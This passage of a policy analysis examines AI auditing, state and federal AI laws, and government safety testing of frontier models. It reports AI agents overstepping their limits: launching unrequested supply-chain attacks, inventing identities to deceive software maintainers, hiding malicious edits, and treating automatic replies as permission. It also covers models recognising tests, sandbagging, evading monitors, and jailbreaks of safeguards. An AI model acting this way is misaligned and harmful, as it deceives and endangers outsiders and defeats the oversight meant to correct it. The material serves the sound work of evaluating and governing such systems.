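There is good evidence that changing the rules for paid testers can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.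 Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded a limit on airborne particles, when 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than finding a hidden aim in a model, so repeat checks would probably catch fewer bad AI testers.

Dean Ball's plan would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. If the government found that a certifier had been negligent, it could withdraw the certifier's licence, and all the developers that certifier had approved would lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. It is a clever answer to the rating problem, although a government might hesitate to penalise several large companies at once.

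Ball's plan also works against Weil's, which would expose developers to larger claims so that they pay for safety. Ball would reduce the claims faced by developers who accept private checks. If the checks were poor, his plan would remove some of the pressure on developers to make their systems safe and do little to replace it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's law, lists Ball among its advisers and notes that he now works at OpenAI.

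### What the states require

American states have so far adopted milder measures than any of these proposals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful models and places its heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

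Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and collects evidence that might justify stricter rules later. But a company can comply with much of the law by writing a weak plan and following it, and nobody can stop it from releasing a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties.

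California's legislators have also considered two bills about private testers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, much as in Ball's plan. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and would let people report auditors who misbehave. It deals with the rating-agency problem more directly than SB 813, but it would not require developers to hire auditors, and neither bill would let a tester block a model.

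New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law omits the ban. Even under the ban, developers would have made the first judgement about a model's risk, and the state could have sued afterwards.

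Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Its SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If an audit finds that a company has broken its promises, the company may face a penalty or a lawsuit, but the auditor cannot hold back a release. A yearly audit may also miss models trained and released between audits. Some bills in Congress would also use private verifiers.

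### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary.

Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories also accept that it "may make sense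 to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and called the standards "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. A few days later he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

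At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

Under the accord, auditors will check only whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a company that sets itself low standards could pass. Each company hires its own auditor, as the banks hired the rating agencies, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board, which can stop a release, but the accord gives no one else the power to act if the board does nothing.

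Clayton has argued that existing law can deal with the harm AI does. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he pointed to consumer protection, product liability, the Justice Department and other agencies. He may well be right about a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice. The accord could also help victims of larger accidents, because a company that ignored its own auditor's warning would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But the victims would have to survive the accident, learn of the warning and sue, and the company would still need enough money to pay them.

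## What government safety tests can and cannot show

Under the White House accord, each developer will hire its own auditor. Government testers take no fee from developers but still need their permission to examine unreleased models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have each examined dozens of models on these terms. AISI publishes enough detail to show what such tests can find and what they miss.

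### How a test runs

A test begins with an agreement about access. The agreements that developers signed in May 2026 cover models before and after release. According to CAISI, they also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The testers then choose which dangerous abilities to look for, such as hacking or helping with a biological weapon, and have to turn each one into tasks they can score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the hacking tests developed. In 2023 the testers asked chatbots questions. Later they set "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They now also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine dozens of steps into one attack.

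Testers usually want to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them matters because a criminal might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its rules, and testing with them shows how hard it is to trick. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's technology department (DSIT), reports that the safeguards of every system the institute (AISI) had tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next.

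Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can repair the faults before release. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI shared its results mostly with developers and within government for its first two years. CAISI treats any repairs as voluntary.

### What a government can add

Developers already test their own models, so a government has to offer something they lack, such as secret knowledge. An official who knows which technical problems defeated past weapons programmes can check whether a model would solve them, while a company's biologists might not know what to ask. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of an intelligence agency, reviewed the design of AISI's hardest simulated network.

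Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a test was any good. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A government can also compare companies. A developer can buy access to a rival's released models, but seldom to its unreleased ones or to versions without safeguards. In July 2026 the British and American bodies together tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker planned to let anyone download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models at hacking. That month AISI also estimated that two other downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials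 can use this gap to estimate how soon an ability that a company now guards will be available to everyone without filters.

Government testers also have no product to sell, so a bad result costs them no revenue. They may still face political pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director and was pushed out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Such episodes probably make it harder to recruit specialists, who can earn far more at AI companies. CAISI also has little protection from political pressure because it has no permanent basis in law.

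### Attacks on simulated networks

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The model had to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

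A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a simulated attack on industrial controls in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial range is therefore better evidence of progress than the rise from 3 to 6. But a single success proves that a model can carry out an attack, and three successes make a fluke unlikely.

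The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody defended the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into it.

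On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

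Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The range had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one important Windows security feature. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services directly. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

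### Attacks that nobody requested

On the cyber ranges, AISI told the models to attack and measured how well they did. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside its task. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in software that other people will install. They switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the test in a simulation with no link to live systems.

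Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked other systems.

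Unlike the older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, calls it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results may be right, since a model could behave better during ordinary programming and worse during a difficult hacking task. Anyone who saw only one result would have misjudged the model, which is a good argument for a second tester.

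AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The model's first customers therefore could not see the findings when they started using it, although OpenAI could have seen them earlier.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for testing and 50 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

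| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, 30 of them pass, and that chance rises to about 3.4%.

Most of the alarms are false. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models are dangerous, so developers who insist that their flagged models are safe will be right about 70% of the time. Officials who hear this claim often may start to ignore the alarms.

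A pass also means less when more of the models tested are dangerous. If 20% of them were dangerous, a model that passed the better test would still have about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. So as models become more powerful and more of them are dangerous, the same test gives less reassurance, even if it catches dangerous models just as reliably.

### Why tests miss dangers

Testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model attacks in 29.2% of runs, testers have a 97% chance of seeing an attack within ten runs. If it attacks once in 10,000 runs, they have only a 1% chance of seeing one in 100 runs, yet customers who ran the model a million times could expect about 100 attacks.

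A model may also fail a task because the testers stopped it too soon. AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A criminal group or a foreign government might well use more tokens than a tester does.

In September the private testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December the same model had broken into AISI's Zero Energy in every completed run. The two results may not conflict, because the targets differed and AISI's router mistake helped the model. But the December result would have surprised anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's abilities.

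Models can also become too capable for a set of tests to measure. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Once the best models solve every task, testers can no longer tell which is more capable or how fast they are improving. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. The next two models exceeded both trends. Even at the February rate, the length would have slightly more than doubled during the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy.

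### Models that recognise a test

The strongest models are now so good at hacking that testers can no longer conclude they are safe by showing that they are unable to do damage. Their safety depends partly on how they behave when they could do damage, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make either kind of test misleading. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, it might follow the rules only because it detects signs that it is being observed.

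The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In one model, o3, this cut the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found that this knowledge made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests, and that part might not carry over to use outside the laboratory.

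The problem remained in 2026, when AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September findings on GPT-6 Astra. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or hold back because it suspects a test. OpenAI's document on the model also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

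Disguising a test is difficult. In April AISI reported on a test in which it placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

GPT-6 Astra can also hide what it is doing. When OpenAI told it to do badly on tests without getting caught, it succeeded, and when told to sabotage a task, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. These experiments show that OpenAI's monitors might not notice if the model deceived testers, but not that it would do so without being told to.

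Suppose the dangerous models in the example of 1,000 detect the test half of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches 40% of them instead of 80%, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 3.4%.

Evaluation awareness also makes it less useful to repeat a test. If 10 dangerous models pass the better test by luck, a second, equally good test would catch 8 of them and reduce the chance that a passing model is dangerous to about 0.3%. But if those 10 passed because they recognised the test, they may recognise the next one too. All 10 would then pass again, and the second test would only wrongly flag more safe models.

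### When the test is the accident

On 21 July 2026 AISI announced that every model in its hacking tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts a model as cheating when it pursues its goal by going outside the task's scope or doing something the instructions forbid. On 25 July, agents in one of AISI's tests began to act against real people.

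The test was a routine comparison of seven models on two cyber ranges, over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

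In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

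AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm but concluded that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that watchful people rather than technical barriers had stopped them. It disclosed the incident on 4 August. Another independent tester reported similar cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

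AISI was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But the instructions did not specifically forbid deceiving people online, because AISI had not thought this necessary. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

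The people whom the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI, a public body with nothing to sell, had exposed outsiders to a risk, much as the developers did in their own tests that summer. It now requires its staff to justify any internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. It kept the internet off during the December test of Zero Energy. But a test without the internet is less realistic, so it may reveal less, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

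### Making tests stronger

Even a poor test can make the public safer. In the example, if developers release only the models that pass, the better test reduces the number of dangerous models released from 50 to 10, and the weaker one reduces it to 30. This benefit depends on someone holding back the models that fail, and on developers keeping their other precautions when a model passes.

Suppose that monitoring after release prevents half of the harm dangerous models do. With monitoring but no test, 50 dangerous models do as much harm as 25 unmonitored ones. If developers stop monitoring models that pass a test, the 30 dangerous models that pass the weaker test do more harm than if there had been no test. Only 10 pass the better test, so it still reduces harm. In this example, a test that replaces monitoring has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to reduce harm overall.

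Testers can improve their chances of finding failures by learning from accidents. In September AISI looked for the same kind of supply-chain attack that had surprised it in July, and it concluded that past incidents are valuable for assessing new models. It also said that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

Testing models earlier would also help. Tests done shortly before release come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, such as the attack in which a model broke into Hugging Face. After that attack, OpenAI began requiring new models to pass its own alignment tests before wide use inside the company. Government testers could examine models at the same stage if developers gave them access.

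Testers also need to know how often they are wrong, but nobody knows what share of dangerous models current tests catch. One way to find out is to give testers models that other researchers have secretly made dangerous and count how many they identify. AISI ran an experiment of this kind in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried to tell them from the others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the second team could not do so reliably.

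The most promising way to detect whether a model was hiding abilities was to train it briefly on a correct solution, which brought hidden abilities out. This training sometimes improved honest models too, which could make them look as if they had been hiding something. It also requires much deeper access than questioning a model or setting it tasks, and under voluntary agreements the developer decides how much access to give.

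## Government power to block a model

A safety test protects the public only if someone holds back the models that fail it. Under the voluntary American agreements, only the developer can hold a model back. Several bills in Congress would give officials that power, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls with much the same effect.

### Advice, emergency orders and approval

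Officials may only be able to advise a developer, they may have emergency power to stop a model if they can show it is dangerous enough, or the developer may need their approval before releasing a model.

The choice between these powers matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they cannot learn more in the time they have. An adviser reports this estimate, and the developer decides whether to release the model. An official with emergency powers may be unable to block the model, because a 5% chance might not meet the legal standard. If release requires an official's approval, the official can withhold it.

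A deadline can make approval much weaker. If a developer may release its model whenever officials fail to decide within 30 days, an overworked agency will let models out without judging them. The United States once regulated medicines this way.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence weak and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She also asked about reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves.

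Doctors elsewhere then discovered that thalidomide harmed unborn children. It injured about 10,000 babies worldwide. Many had missing or malformed limbs, and a large share died. The German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. There were a few cases in the United States too, because Richardson-Merrell had given American doctors more than 2 million tablets for trials that needed no official permission.

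In 1962 Congress ended the automatic permission, so companies had to wait for the FDA's approval. It also gave the agency more control over trials and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. That last requirement did little to address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The old safety review had kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because one reviewer stubbornly withheld approval.

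The economist Sam Peltzman examined the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated from the size of the market that they would have kept introducing about 40 a year without the law, so he blamed it for the whole drop. He also found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. By his estimate, it cost patients about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

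Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Thalidomide had probably made companies and doctors more careful whatever Congress did. Some of the missing drugs would also have been close copies of existing ones. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Research productivity fell in both countries but fell much more in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part but not all of the decline.

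Peltzman's view that the earlier market had sold few useless drugs also looks doubtful. After 1962, the FDA had expert panels review the drugs introduced since 1938, and eventually judged about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors and patients had kept buying many of them for years because they couldn't tell from one patient's recovery whether the drug had caused it. Buyers of AI models face a similar problem with hidden faults.

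### Two ways to be wrong

An official can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something good. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too numerous to count. Victims of a bad drug can testify, whereas people who die because a good drug came late seldom learn that it would have saved them.

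This imbalance can make officials too strict. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being harmful, would do harm *H* if it is harmful, and would bring benefit *B* if it is safe. Blocking it is better for society when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *B* is 10 and *H* is 90, society should block models that have more than a 10% chance of being harmful. But an official who takes full blame for harm and only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits will block any model with more than a 1/91 chance of being harmful, or about 1.1%.

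The same official may be too lenient about the largest harms, because the official can lose no more than a career. If the harm were 1 million units instead of 90, society should block the model at any risk above about 1 in 100,000. But if the official would be blamed no more for this harm than for the smaller one, the official would still block the model only at risks above 1.1%. A judgment-proof company has the same weakness, because its losses stop growing long before the harm does.

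AI officials may also face blame for blocking too much. The president wants American companies to stay ahead of China. These companies are powerful and can measure how much money a delay costs them, so they can complain much more effectively than the unknown patients who might have benefited from a blocked drug. The FDA's experience is therefore an uncertain guide to which error AI officials would make more often.

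Even an unbiased official would make both errors with imperfect tests. In the earlier example, a test of 1,000 models flagged 40 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones. If officials blocked every flagged model, they would lose the benefits of about 2.4 safe models for each dangerous one they stopped. That would be justified if the dangerous models might kill thousands of people, but not if they only gave wrong advice about refunds.

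### The American blocks of 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 seemed to rule out requiring government approval for new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the order as not authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

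Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and did so that night. Its less powerful models stayed available.

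The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said officials told it they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos and added the safeguards to keep the public from using its hacking abilities. Anyone who got past them would have a tool that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

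Anthropic replied that the method unlocked the abilities in only one specific case. It believed that the same method worked on competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The British testers found that they could bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined, which is good evidence for this warning. A workable rule would have to specify how general a bypass must be, or how long it must take experts to find, before officials recall a model.

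Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kahn reports that some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company wanted to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball wrote that he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

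The administration lifted the controls around the end of June, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then it had also influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to launch openly on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

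In late July the White House sent leading developers a draft of the framework that the June order had called for. It finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls this a licensing system with no clear legal basis. The order disclaimed licensing, and OpenAI formally agreed to its delay. But it did so two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects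 mainly to the secrecy, because a company cannot correct a fault if it doesn't know the standard, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike.

Export controls also give companies little chance to appeal. In a 2018 law, Congress largely exempted them from the usual court review of agency decisions, apparently with weapons and sensitive technology in mind. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, but that is a much harder case to win than showing that officials had poor reasons.

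### What the bills would allow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ over who runs the tests and whether a developer has to wait for permission.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private tester, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. A tester that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

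How often the Secretary could act would depend on the definition of that risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The definition doesn't specify a probability, so a court might have to decide whether a 5% chance is material.

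The private testers would instead ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A tester could therefore conclude that a model does more harm than good on average, while the Secretary could not act because the danger was not yet imminent.

The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so its managers would probably worry more about the criminal penalties for wilful violations.

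Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would leave stricter state laws in force, while the July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision keeps the private testers and the government's power to block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

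Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system. Private organisations would test advanced models, and developers could not release them without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The draft SAFE AI Act gives the government the largest role in testing. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet official standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably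 dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated research.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would make blocking a model much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The harm would have to be as large as the FRONTIER Act requires, and the danger foreseeable and near. Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He has a point, since the department used export controls in June without asking a judge.

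| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | What must be shown | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private testers | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Quick hearing, then federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private testers | The government | No binding federal safety standards | Full text unpublished in late November |
| MONITOR Act | Private testers | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer must obtain approval | Ordinary court review, unless the bill limits it |
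| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger | Ordinary court review, unless the bill limits it |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm | A judge decides before any block |

Under ordinary court review, a company can ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision. The court mostly considers whether the agency followed the law and gave sensible reasons, not whether it was right about the technology.

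Dario Amodei has since proposed measures beyond those in his company's draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November he called for mandatory risk assessments before training and for government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

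Two narrower bills contain exceptions that could limit the government's power. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, much as drug companies could before 1962. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed that attack two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

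None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Trump might well veto a strong bill, since he has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

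### The European Union's powers

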